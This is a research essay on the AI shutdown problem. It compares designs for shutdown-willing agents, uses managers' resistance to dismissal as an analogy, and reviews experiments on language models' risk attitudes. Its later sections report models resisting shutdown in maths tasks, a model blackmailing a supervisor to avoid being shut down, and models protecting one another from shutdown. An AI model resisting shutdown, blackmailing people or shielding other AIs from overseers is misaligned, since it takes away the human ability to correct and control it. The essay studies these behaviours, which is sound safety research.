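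If an agent's preferences about shutdown are independent of its preferences about the task, its utility is a sum of two parts. Benavoli and colleagues show that no agent with such a utility can be both useful and reliably willing to shut down. They propose making the value of shutdown depend on what the human has said, so that stopping is better after "shut down" and worse after "don't shut down". They show that an agent that gives the instruction strict priority can meet the requirements of the shutdown problem, but concede that such preferences are hard to learn from data.

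Giving obedience strict priority can backfire if designers score the result instead of the agent's choice. Suppose an agent that tries to shut down has a 0.1% chance of failing, and a failed attempt counts as disobedience. An expected-utility maximiser with strict priority for obedience still tries, because trying gives it a 99.9% chance of obeying and ignoring the command gives it none. For a strict maximin agent, both options have the same worst result, disobedience, so it breaks the tie by task performance and ignores the command. Scoring the agent's choice, as Nayebi does, avoids this tie. It also avoids a danger that Soares and colleagues mention, in which an agent that must preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" spends vast resources checking repeatedly that it can still stop.

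### The safety tax

Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem, such as POST, can have a very high safety tax, meaning the performance that people give up to make a system safer. Longer runs are often better for the user because the agent can do more good in them. But a neutral agent in a gridworld chooses the short run half the time, so the number of coins it misses grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they would be richer whether or not they went to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

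The usefulness score leaves out this loss because it counts only the coins available at the length the agent chose. In the main gridworld, ignoring discounting and mistakes, an agent that always takes the long run collects 3, and one that chooses evenly between the two lengths averages 2.5. With two lengths, the loss approaches half the long run's value as that value grows. When Thornley and colleagues call the tax small, they mean that their agents needed about as much training as ordinary ones to collect coins effectively.

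Thornley's partial answer is that agents in the real world would rarely choose directly how long to run, so they wouldn't need to choose at random whether to continue useful work, and that Neutrality+ allows them to invest. They would still be reckless about getting shut down. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and it earns a further $100 if it keeps running. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%. The neutral agent steals, which leaves the user with about $3 on average instead of $100. Thornley replies that overseers can shut the agent down, retrain it to dislike stealing, and repeat this for each new fault. That is reassuring if people can recover from the first mistake.

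The other designs also have drawbacks. Nayebi's agent always waits for approval, which does worse than the best policy in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game. Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding the tax by using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test a development process, then building AIs with other goals. They admit that the deployed AIs would no longer have a tripwire.

Thorstad thinks that whether the tax is justified depends on how strongly agents would resist shutdown without these designs, and that existing arguments and experiments don't show that the problem is severe. A worst-case rule can strengthen or weaken the case for the tax. A heavy tax could be justified for the maximin agent that would sacrifice almost all its output to disable its switch, but a maximin agent that already stops to avoid harming people needs no further incentive to stop.

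## Company managers who resist removal

Company managers provide a human test of the argument. An investor can spread money across hundreds of firms, but a manager usually has one job and can't diversify away the large loss of income and reputation that dismissal brings. If managers give extra weight to bad outcomes, they should be willing to sacrifice a good deal of the firm's money to avoid dismissal.

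Managers can resist removal by lowering the firm's risk, so that no crisis gives anyone a reason to replace them, or by making themselves costly to replace. Both are self-protection in the sense used earlier.

### Lowering the firm's risk

Suppose a business has a 10% chance each year of a slump that would get its manager dismissed. The manager buys an unrelated business of the same size with an equal, independent risk. If the board dismisses the manager only when both businesses slump in the same year, the chance of dismissal falls to 1%. Shareholders gain nothing from the lower risk, because they could have bought shares in both businesses themselves.

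In *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers*, Amihud and Lev (1981) proposed that one reason firms merge with others in unrelated industries is that managers want to reduce the risk to their own jobs. They found that firms with no large shareholder to watch the managers made more of these mergers and were more diversified than firms with one.

Such mergers may not make firms safer. Lubatkin and O'Neill (1987), in *Merger Strategies and Capital Market Risk*, studied 297 large mergers and found that every type was associated with a significant increase in firm-specific risk, the risk a manager can't spread. Managers may still merge for safety and misjudge the result. Shareholders can still benefit from acquisitions that do reduce risk. Douka and Holmen (2000), in *Managerial ownership and risk-reducing acquisitions*, suggest that managers make them when skills tied to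 their firm are at stake, but found that they raised the firm's value if the managers owned shares.

Bengt Holmström's 1999 work on career concerns describes another reason for managers to be cautious. Nobody knows exactly how able a manager is, so employers infer it from results, and a risky project can damage the manager's reputation. Suppose employers think a manager has a 50% chance of being able, and the wage is always 100 times their current estimate of that chance. The project succeeds 80% of the time under an able manager and 20% under a weak one. Success would raise the wage from 50 to 80, and failure would cut it to 20. The average is still 50, so only a risk-averse manager has a reason to avoid the project.

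If failure also leads to dismissal and a wage of zero, the project is worth 40 on average. A risk-neutral manager would then give up 10 to avoid the project, a manager with square-root utility would give up 30, and a maximin manager would give up anything short of 50. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected mathematical errors in Holmström's basic model and found that its results remain qualitatively the same.

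A strict maximin manager would not pay for the merger in the first example, because it leaves a 1% chance of dismissal. Managers who pay for such partial reductions must be following a milder rule. *A View Inside Corporate Risk Management*, a survey of executives who make hedging decisions, provides more direct evidence of the rule they use. Risk-averse executives were more likely to estimate their firm's exposure with fat-tailed distributions, which give extreme losses a higher probability.

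### Becoming costly to replace

In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), Shleifer and Vishny analyse managers who use the firm's resources to make themselves hard to replace. A secretary can design a filing system that nobody else understands. A railway's chief executive can invest spare cash in the railway instead of paying dividends, which ties more of the shareholders' money to a business that the executive runs better than any available replacement.

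The model works as follows:

1. The manager chooses an investment I at a cost of p per unit. Before the manager's pay, the firm is worth a × B(I) − p × I, where a is the manager's ability and B(I) rises more slowly as I grows.
2. Nobody can recover the investment by selling it, and the best available replacement has a lower ability, b.
3. The board ignores money already spent and compares profits under the two managers. The manager's pay rises with the gap, (a − b) × B(I).
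4. The manager owns a share s of the firm and chooses I to maximise pay plus the value of those shares.

Shareholders would want the firm to stop investing when a × B′(I) = p. The manager stops when

s × [a × B′(I) − p] + (1 − s) × k × (a − b) × B′(I) = 0,

where k is the part of each extra unit of the gap that goes to the manager as pay. The second term is positive, so the first must be negative. The last units of investment therefore cost more than they earn.

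Suppose a is 10, b is 8, B(I) is 2√I, p is 1, s is 5% and k is 10%. The best investment for the firm is 100, but the manager chooses about 190. This lowers the firm's value before pay from 100 to about 86 and raises the manager's pay from 4 to 5.5. A manager who owned half the firm would invest only 104.

A manager's strategy for resisting removal depends on investments that a successor can't undo. Hiring loyal staff doesn't work, because the next manager can dismiss them. An AI agent could similarly entrench itself by writing software that only it can maintain.

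This model involves no risk, so the manager would waste the firm's money on job security even without a worst-case rule. Entrenchment is therefore weak evidence for premise 1, however much it costs shareholders.

### What managers did when laws protected them

In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, many American states passed business combination laws to make this harder. A buyer who acquired a large stake without the board's prior agreement could not merge with the company or buy its assets for three to five years. Managers lobbied for some of these laws, and executives at the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's antitakeover statute.

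The laws protected firms incorporated in a state, wherever they operated. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used this to separate the effect of a law from that of the local economy. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, for example, they could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. Both faced the same local conditions, but only the Delaware firm's managers gained protection. The data set had 224,188 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

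Gormley and Matsa used the same laws to study risk in *Playing it Safe?* (working paper 2014, journal publication 2016). They compared protected firms with unprotected firms in the same industry that were headquartered in the same state.

| Study | Outcome | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Production workers' wages | About 1% higher |
| | White-collar wages | About 4% higher |
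| | Yearly chance that a firm closes or sells a plant | About 2 points lower, from 9% |
| | Yearly chance that a plant is new to the firm | About 2 points lower, from 6.5% |
| | Productivity and return on capital | Lower |
| Gormley and Matsa | Share price volatility | About 5% lower |
| | Cash holdings | 13% higher |
| | Number of acquisitions | 27% higher |

Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers protected from takeovers prefer a quiet life. Closing a plant means confronting unions, and opening one means learning a new business, so these managers closed and opened fewer plants.

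Gormley and Matsa found that managers did more to make their firms safer, including making more acquisitions. Two-thirds of the extra acquisitions took firms into new industries, and acquirers' shares lost 1.2% on average around the announcements. Acquisitions increased only in firms with above-median debt or below-median cash flow, and in firms whose managers owned above-median stakes. The increase was strongest among chief executives under 55. Managers who made more acquisitions were also less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

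Bertrand and Mullainathan found no increase in diversification, but Gormley and Matsa did. They say earlier studies missed the increase in acquisitions because of two common statistical errors.

### Why protection can increase caution

Gormley and Matsa's results suggest that managers became more cautious once they were protected from takeovers. If fear of removal had been making them cautious, protection should have made them bolder. One explanation is that caution had made a takeover more likely, because buyers look for firms that could be worth more under someone else, such as those that avoid every risky but profitable project. Managers can also lose their jobs by taking too much risk, if the firm runs into a crisis.

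The next table gives invented chances that a manager will lose the job under a bold strategy and a safe one.

| Cause of removal | Bold strategy | Safe strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 10% | 2% |
| Takeover, before the law | 3% | 15% |
| Takeover, after the law | 1% | 3% |
| Total before the law | 13% | 17% |
| Total after the law | 11% | 5% |

A manager who cares only about keeping the job takes risks before the law and avoids them afterwards. Fear of removal drives both choices, but the law changes whether boldness or caution is more likely to get the manager removed. The same would apply to an agent whose overseers replace it both for causing accidents and for achieving too little. If they stopped replacing it for achieving too little, it would have more reason to be cautious, even though it would be safer from removal overall.

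Gormley and Matsa's other findings partly fit this account. The response was concentrated in firms closer to distress, which had more to gain from avoiding a crisis, and among younger executives, who had more of their careers left to lose. But it was also concentrated among managers with large shareholdings, who may have feared for their wealth rather than their jobs. The study is therefore stronger evidence that managers dislike risk than that they dislike it because they might be removed.

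### Which findings still stand

Researchers have reused the takeover laws so often that some of their results are probably coincidences. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, counted 114 outcomes that earlier studies had tested, of which 73 were statistically significant by the usual standard. If the laws had no effect, about six of the 114 tests would still pass that standard by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, 28 results remained significant, including results on wages and on plant openings and closures.

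However, none of the outcomes directly related to takeovers was statistically significant, even before the correction. If the laws barely changed the threat of takeover, managers' behaviour afterwards can't show how people respond to protection.

Legal scholars have reason to expect that the antitakeover laws had little effect. In 1985, Delaware's courts approved the poison pill, a plan that dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by giving rights to the other shareholders. A board can usually adopt one within a day, so managers had strong protection without any new statute. In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, Karpoff and Wittry (2018) accounted for court decisions, other state laws and firms' existing defences, which changed the conclusions of nine earlier studies. They still rejected the view that every effect was spurious, partly because using a poison pill can have drawbacks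 for managers and directors.

Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, retested the seven outcomes in Karpoff and Wittry's main analysis with newer methods for laws that take effect at different times, and found "scant evidence" that the laws had consistent effects. When Baker reproduced Karpoff and Wittry's simplest analysis, one of those outcomes, cash, fell by 0.8% of a firm's assets after a business combination law took effect, whereas Gormley and Matsa had found that it rose.

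Baker's seven outcomes do not include wages, plant closures or acquisitions. The findings on wages and plants have passed a stricter statistical test, but the objection about poison pills applies to them too. There is also evidence from outside the takeover laws that managers prefer safety. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, studied a change in the accounting rules for executives' stock options. Managers of affected firms moved investment from riskier businesses to safer ones, while total investment changed little. This is evidence that managers are cautious when their pay gives them less reason to take risks, but it doesn't show what they would do to avoid dismissal.

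### Paying managers to leave

A golden parachute is a payment promised to an executive who loses the job after a takeover. It is a form of insurance because it makes removal less costly to the manager without making removal less likely. If managers resist takeovers because they fear removal, parachutes should reduce their resistance.

The size of a manager's golden parachute affects which takeover bids the manager accepts. Suppose the job is worth $10 million to a manager who owns 5% of the firm. The manager accepts a bid if the parachute plus 5% of the resulting change in the total value of the shares exceeds $10 million.

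| Parachute | Bids the manager accepts |
|---|---|
| None | Those that gain shareholders more than $200 million |
| $8 million | Those that gain them more than $40 million |
| $10 million | All those that gain them anything |
| $12 million | Those that lose them less than $40 million, and all better ones |

Like the compensation in utility indifference, a golden parachute works best when it exactly offsets the manager's loss. Fich, Tran and Walkling (2010), in *On the Importance of Golden Parachutes*, warn that too small a parachute could lead managers to resist a bid stubbornly, while too large a parachute could lead them to rush to sell at any price. In 851 bids from 1999 to 2007, they found that the target's shareholders benefited when the parachute was more important to the target's chief executive.

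The effect of golden parachutes on shareholders is disputed. In 1985, Richard Lambert and David Larcker found that share prices rose by about 3% when firms adopted them. The rise might reflect better incentives, but investors may also have taken the adoption as a sign that a takeover was coming. In *Golden Parachutes and the Wealth of Shareholders* (2014), Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang linked parachutes to higher expected takeover premiums, partly through their effect on executives' incentives. Yet firms that adopted them had unusually poor share returns around the adoption and afterwards. In a 2010 version, they reported that firms with parachutes were more likely to receive a takeover offer, but that shareholders got a lower premium when a deal happened.

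Golden parachutes may reduce managers' resistance to takeovers, but they may also weaken the discipline that the threat of removal provides. A manager who will be comfortable after a takeover has less reason to prevent one by running the firm well.

Executives who are about to retire lose little if they are removed, even without a special payment. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen found that firms were much more likely to receive successful takeover bids when their chief executives were close to 65. The premiums were similar to those for firms with younger executives, so the older ones don't seem to have sold cheaply. This is some of the clearest evidence that what managers personally stand to lose from removal affects how much they resist it.

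### Gambling when removal is near

Managers who already expect to lose their jobs sometimes take large risks, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a firm owes 100 and its manager will keep the job only if the firm can repay. A cautious plan preserves the firm's assets, while a gamble has a 10% chance of doubling them and a 90% chance of halving them.

| Assets now | Chance of keeping the job, cautious plan | Chance of keeping the job, gamble |
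|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100% | 10% |
| 80 | 0% | 10% |

The manager of the stronger firm is cautious, but the manager of the weaker firm has nothing left to lose and gambles. The gamble cuts the weaker firm's average value from 80 to 52, and its creditors bear the loss.

The standard example of failing firms taking bigger risks is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Many insolvent lenders stayed open, attracted government-insured deposits, and put them into riskier investments. The evidence from ordinary firms is mixed. In 2008, Assaf Eisdorfer found signs that financially distressed firms invest more when uncertainty is high, while healthy firms invest less. In 2016, Erik Gilje found that oil and gas companies chose less risky projects as they approached distress. Gormley and Matsa found that indebted firms also became more cautious. These results are compatible if most troubled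 firms can still save themselves by being careful and only the rest gamble. Lenders' restrictions may also prevent gambles that managers would like to take.

Political leaders can face much worse than losing their jobs. In *War and Punishment*, Hein Goemans argued that leaders of moderately repressive regimes can expect prison, exile or death whether they lose a war narrowly or disastrously, so they have reason to keep fighting for a small chance of victory. He applied this argument to Germany's leaders, who turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 even though it was likely to bring the United States into the First World War.

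Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in 2015 that dictatorships that concentrate power in one ruler became less likely to democratise when neighbouring countries prosecuted human rights abusers. Other dictatorships did not, apparently because their elites had a better chance of protecting their interests after a transition. This supports the second premise more directly than the studies of managers do, because resistance grew when leaving office looked worse. But countries whose neighbours hold trials may differ from other countries in other ways.

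### Where the comparison breaks down

A dismissed manager can find another job, retire or sue, so dismissal is rarely ruin. An agent that can do nothing for its goal after shutdown may have more reason to resist than a manager does. If its resources also become worthless at shutdown, it has no reason to save them for later, as a manager might.

Managers are also easy to compensate because they want income for themselves. A golden parachute is worth something to an agent only if someone will use the money for the agent's goal after it is shut down, and anyone proposing to pay AI systems to cooperate has to address this problem.

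Courts limit how managers can resist removal. Lobbying for a new law or buying an unrelated company is usually legal, but threatening directors or destroying records can lead to prison. The studies therefore cover managers who have ruled out the most dangerous forms of resistance, and an agent that isn't deterred by punishment may not rule them out.

Finally, a firm can't copy its manager, so it loses the manager's knowledge when it dismisses them. The strategy Shleifer and Vishny describe depends on that loss. Overseers who save a copy of an agent can shut it down and still use its knowledge later, so the agent gains less by becoming indispensable, though a hidden copy could still help it resist.

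## What tests of language models show

Researchers can copy a language model, retrain it and put it through the same situation thousands of times, so they can test parts of the argument about shutdown separately: whether models have stable attitudes to risk, whether training can change those attitudes, and whether models resist shutdown or modification. Even if the answer to all three is yes, it doesn't follow that cautious models resist more. To find out, researchers would have to change a model's attitude to risk and measure whether its resistance changes too.

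### How cautious models are about money

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a series of choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. The sure amount at which a model stops gambling shows how much expected value it will give up for certainty. In one test, the gamble paid either half or 1.5 times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million.

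| Model | Expected value given up at $10 | Expected value given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Less than 4% | Less than 4% |

At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would take about $7.6 million for sure over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million.

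The decision rules in earlier sections don't predict this pattern, at least in their simple forms. A strict maximin agent would give up as much as 50% of the expected value at any stakes, because it would accept any sure amount above the lower prize. An agent using CVaR or maxmin expected utility would also give up a constant percentage if it valued money in proportion to its amount, and one with square-root utility would give up about 7% at any stakes. Exponential utility makes an agent more cautious as the stakes rise, but much too quickly. With α at 0.01, the agent would give up about 1% at $10, 43% at $1,000 and almost 50% at $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying people, who also become more cautious when more is at stake, or that training may have taught the models to be careful with important decisions.

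All the gambles had even odds, so they can't show how models treat rare disasters, where the rules differ most. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The models were also given the odds, so the tests don't measure ambiguity aversion.

In a simpler test with a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, newer models were closer to risk-neutral. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure option when it was worth about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 when it was worth about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral in this test. Better arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the change. The team had two other models review 13,538 choices that went against expected value, and found that most older models had also calculated the expected value correctly. The older models were more likely to let details of the scenario overrule the calculation. Newer models may therefore have a habit of calculating expected value and acting on it,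 which they might not follow when a task doesn't look like a gamble.

### Whether the same attitude appears in different tasks

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 100 people on steering a drone, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing money. At each step, the model or person first rated the danger and then chose how boldly to act. This let the researchers distinguish a model that misjudges danger from one that recognizes it but still takes the risk.

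Five of the six models kept the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models were less consistent across tasks in how strongly they responded to a rise in perceived danger. They also differed from one another less than the people did.

Mikaelson and colleagues' results suggest that even the ranking of models by caution can change from one test to another. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most cautious of the frontier models when the choices concerned only sums of money. In more realistic scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 behaved almost exactly as it had with sums of money, but Claude Opus 5 was much more cautious than the others. A developer who used one test to choose a cautious model might therefore pick the wrong one for a different job.

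Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 were all more cautious when deciding about a person's resources than about their own. When deciding for a person, they may be estimating what that person would want instead of expressing their own attitude, so this caution may reveal little about how they would treat their own shutdown.

### Choices about a model's own autonomy

One of the realistic scenarios is more closely related to oversight. The model chooses between two sets of rules for how many of its decisions it may make without human review. In one version, the first set allows 14 of every 100 decisions. The second has an even chance of allowing 80 or, if errors trigger a safety review, only 10, for an average of 45.

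Claude Opus 5 took the sure option of 14. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated autonomy as a quantity to maximise and chose the gamble even when the sure option was 34.

A strict maximin agent that wanted autonomy would also take the sure 14, because the gamble might leave it with 10. Claude Opus 5 gave a different reason. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake, and that oversight could catch mistakes it would miss. Both reasons lead to the same choice here, but an agent afraid of losing autonomy might resist closer supervision, while one that thinks supervision is useful would not. Offering a sure 9 against the same gamble would distinguish them. The first agent would gamble, since even the worst result is better than 9, and the second might still prefer the 9. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its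 choice.

The study also included a mild form of modification. In some versions, the tokens a model won determined how strongly its later responses would be steered towards helpful behaviour. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 chose more cautiously for themselves in these versions than when the tokens determined how much computing power they would get. This suggests they distinguish changes to their behaviour from changes to their resources, but it doesn't show that they would resist either.

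The results most relevant to ruin came from scenarios in which the low outcome crossed a threshold with a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models that were cautious in these scenarios stayed cautious however the researchers reworded the prompt. On a scale where the gamble's two results are 0 and 1, rewording moved the switching point by at most 0.06, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 when the low outcome was just a smaller quantity. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that some models treat such a threshold as a line they must not cross. A model might avoid shutdown just as firmly if a prompt described it as such a threshold, but no scenario tested this.

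### Training models to be risk-averse

The proposal to pay AIs not to rebel requires that caution trained with small sums persist when the stakes are enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether it can. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then had it choose between a likely modest payment, which stood in for cooperating, and a less likely prize far larger than the world economy, which stood in for rebelling.

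| Training method | What the model learns from | Cooperative choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples of risk-averse choices | About 70% |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 52% |
| Activation steering | Nothing; researchers adjust its internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The team found similar effects in smaller and larger models and in two other model families. A separate model trained to score answers rated risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, so judging such choices seems easier than making them.

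The study describes 70% as too unreliable for a safety measure. If an AI had ten independent opportunities to rebel and a 30% chance of taking each, it would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once. The 30% in the experiment is a share of different questions, so it may not equal the chance of rebelling at each opportunity, but 70% is still far below the consistency that developers would need.

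Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models without example gambles of this kind. They wrote a constitution, a short description of a risk-averse character with α set at 0.01 per dollar. They put the constitution in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy, without the constitution, to respond as the first would to 960 everyday questions about uncertain decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. The next table gives the share of cooperative choices, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes, for the constitution that worked best on each model.

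| Model | Before training | After training | Constitution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

All four models could play the character when the prompt described it, but only the two Gemma models learned it well enough to play it without the description. Statements about identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than instructions for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

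The researchers also changed the form of the choice, for instance by hiding it in a longer piece of work or describing the odds only in words. The two Qwen models did much better on these questions than on the standard ones, choosing the intended option 90% and 95% of the time. Versions of the same models trained on example gambles chose it between 46% and 57% of the time.

Training made Gemma-4-31B too cautious. When dividing a budget between a gamble and a safe option, it always put everything into the safe option. It also refused all 64 gambles that an agent with α = 0.01 should accept, although an untrained copy with the same constitution in its prompt accepted every one. A model like this may behave more like a strict maximin agent than like the agent its developers intended, which would make its cooperation harder to buy.

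Dhoot and colleagues found that, as a side effect, training strengthened all four models' preference for smaller rewards that come sooner. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share of answers choosing such rewards rose from 33% to an average of 72%. A stronger preference for sooner rewards reduces the incentive to prevent a later shutdown, so a fall in resistance after this training might come from that preference instead of from caution.

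Using a worst-case rule as the training objective is different from all of these methods. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes an earlier method by Chaudhary and colleagues that is meant to make harmful answers rarer by improving a model's average score on its worst responses (conditional value at risk, or CVaR).

It doesn't teach the model to be cautious with its own resources. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and proposes training a single model whose risk aversion users can set each time they run it.

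### Whether models resist shutdown

Thorstad calls a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models tested, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

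When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that unclear instructions explained an earlier version of these results. In their version of the test, they counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt told it to allow shutdown. When the prompt also made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the model complied every time. The same instructions eliminated resistance in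 o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each.

The researchers also told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. All three complied every time. This is the most direct evidence on whether permanence matters, but the researchers tested it only with the clearer instructions, which had already eliminated resistance. Permanence might still matter when the instructions leave the model more room to choose. Even zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

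Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the study by Schlatter and colleagues:

- Continuing the task would not have caused any significant harm, so the test doesn't show that models would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe.
- It is a single study of a single task.
- Most of the problem comes from one model, Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions can remove the effect.

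The third reason is the weakest, because Grok 4 stands out only when the models are told to comply. Without that instruction, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The first reason is stronger, because a model that treats finishing some maths problems as harmless has no reason to stop as a precaution.

### Why models resist

The results of the maths experiments are consistent with an objective that rewards completing the task, under which shutdown is a loss only if it comes before the work is done. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked for shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers, all three models complied every time. The models may also have misunderstood the situation. In a third of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro had no advance warning and failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

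This explanation makes a built-in desire to survive less likely, but Omohundro's argument never depended on one. The experiments show that a clear instruction can outweigh a model's reason to keep working, at least in simple tasks with current training methods. They provide no evidence of a worst-case rule, since an ordinary agent trying to finish its task would have the same reason to resist shutdown.

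The behavior in another experiment is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. As Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a later version, the researchers gave models no explicit goal and told them their replacement would have the same goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the replacement really shared their goals.

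That doubt resembles the reasoning of a maximin agent that refuses retraining because the successor might turn out badly. But the researchers did not measure the models' attitudes to risk, and blackmail is not obviously cautious, since it could anger the supervisor or lead to an immediate shutdown. A model that already expects to be replaced has little to lose by taking that risk, like the manager of a failing firm who gambles to save the job.

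Models may also resist the shutdown of other models. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another. The researchers suggested several explanations, including imitation of people who protect each other and a general reluctance to harm other agents. The second explanation complicates the rival argument that an agent cautious about causing harm will defer. If the agent counts switching off another AI as a harm, its caution gives it a reason to disobey overseers who ask it to help with a shutdown.

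### Whether caution changes resistance

None of the experiments described so far varied a model's attitude to risk and then measured whether it resisted shutdown. Dhoot and colleagues came closest. Before and after training, they gave their models 953 multiple-choice questions designed to measure a "survival instinct". They also trained versions with a risk-neutral character, a risk-seeking character and an unrelated one, the keeper of a small-town mineral collection. The next table gives the share of answers that the study scored as matching the survival instinct. The risk-averse figures are averages over 12 constitutions.

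| Model | Before training | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking | Mineral keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 64% | 69% | 50% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 68% | 78% | 80% | 56% | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69% | 74% | 79% | 57% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79% | 73% | 76% | 27% | 64% |

Risk-averse training raised the score on three models and lowered it on the fourth. The rise can't be attributed to risk aversion, because the risk-neutral versions scored higher than the risk-averse ones on all four models. Something the two characters share, such as careful calculation, may have had more effect than their attitude to risk.

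It is also unclear what a high score means. On a similar set of questions about seeking wealth, the risk-seeking version of Gemma-4-31B scored 27% and the mineral keeper 93%, although the risk-seeking version's constitution says that it can never have enough. Reversed scoring on those questions would explain this. If the survival questions were also scored in reverse, the risk-seeking versions would have the strongest survival instinct on three of the four models, instead of the weakest or close to it.

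Even when scored correctly, these answers show only what a model says it would choose. A model may say it wants to keep running and still comply with a shutdown request, or say it doesn't and then resist one.

### An experiment that would test both arguments

A better experiment would give differently trained versions of the same model a real opportunity to resist, inside a secure simulation. It would include some situations where caution should increase resistance and others where caution should reduce it. Suppose the model earns $300 if it finishes its work and nothing if it is stopped. The table compares a risk-neutral version with one that has exponential utility with α = 0.01.

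| Situation | Risk-neutral version | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 10% chance of shutdown, and $60 buys certain protection | Accepts the risk | Pays for protection |
| There is a 10% chance of shutdown, and resisting has an 80% chance of bringing $1,000 but otherwise ends in shutdown | Resists | Leaves the switch alone |
| Continuing has a 5% chance of an accident that costs the model $500, and it can stop safely | Continues | Stops |

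In the first situation, protection is worth $30 to the risk-neutral version and about $107 to the risk-averse one. In the second, the risk-averse version gives up a much larger average payment for a better chance of getting something. If training in risk aversion changed behaviour in all three situations as predicted, this would be good evidence that the attitude to risk caused the change. If the model instead resisted more often in all three, or less often in all three, the cause would more likely be a change in its character or obedience.

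The experimenters would need to rule out other explanations. All payments should arrive at the same time, so that a preference for earlier payment doesn't affect the result. A version trained on an unrelated character would show the effect of training alone. They should also check that the models understand the situation and treat the payments as real, because if a model treats the scenario as a puzzle, its answers may not show how it would treat a real shutdown.

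Each situation should also be tested with and without a clear instruction to allow shutdown. With the instruction, the model might resist too rarely for any difference between the versions to show. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, for example, would take about 1,100 runs of each version. The experimenters could then repeat the test with shutdown described as temporary or permanent, and with retraining in place of shutdown, to see whether the model's caution depends on what it stands to lose.
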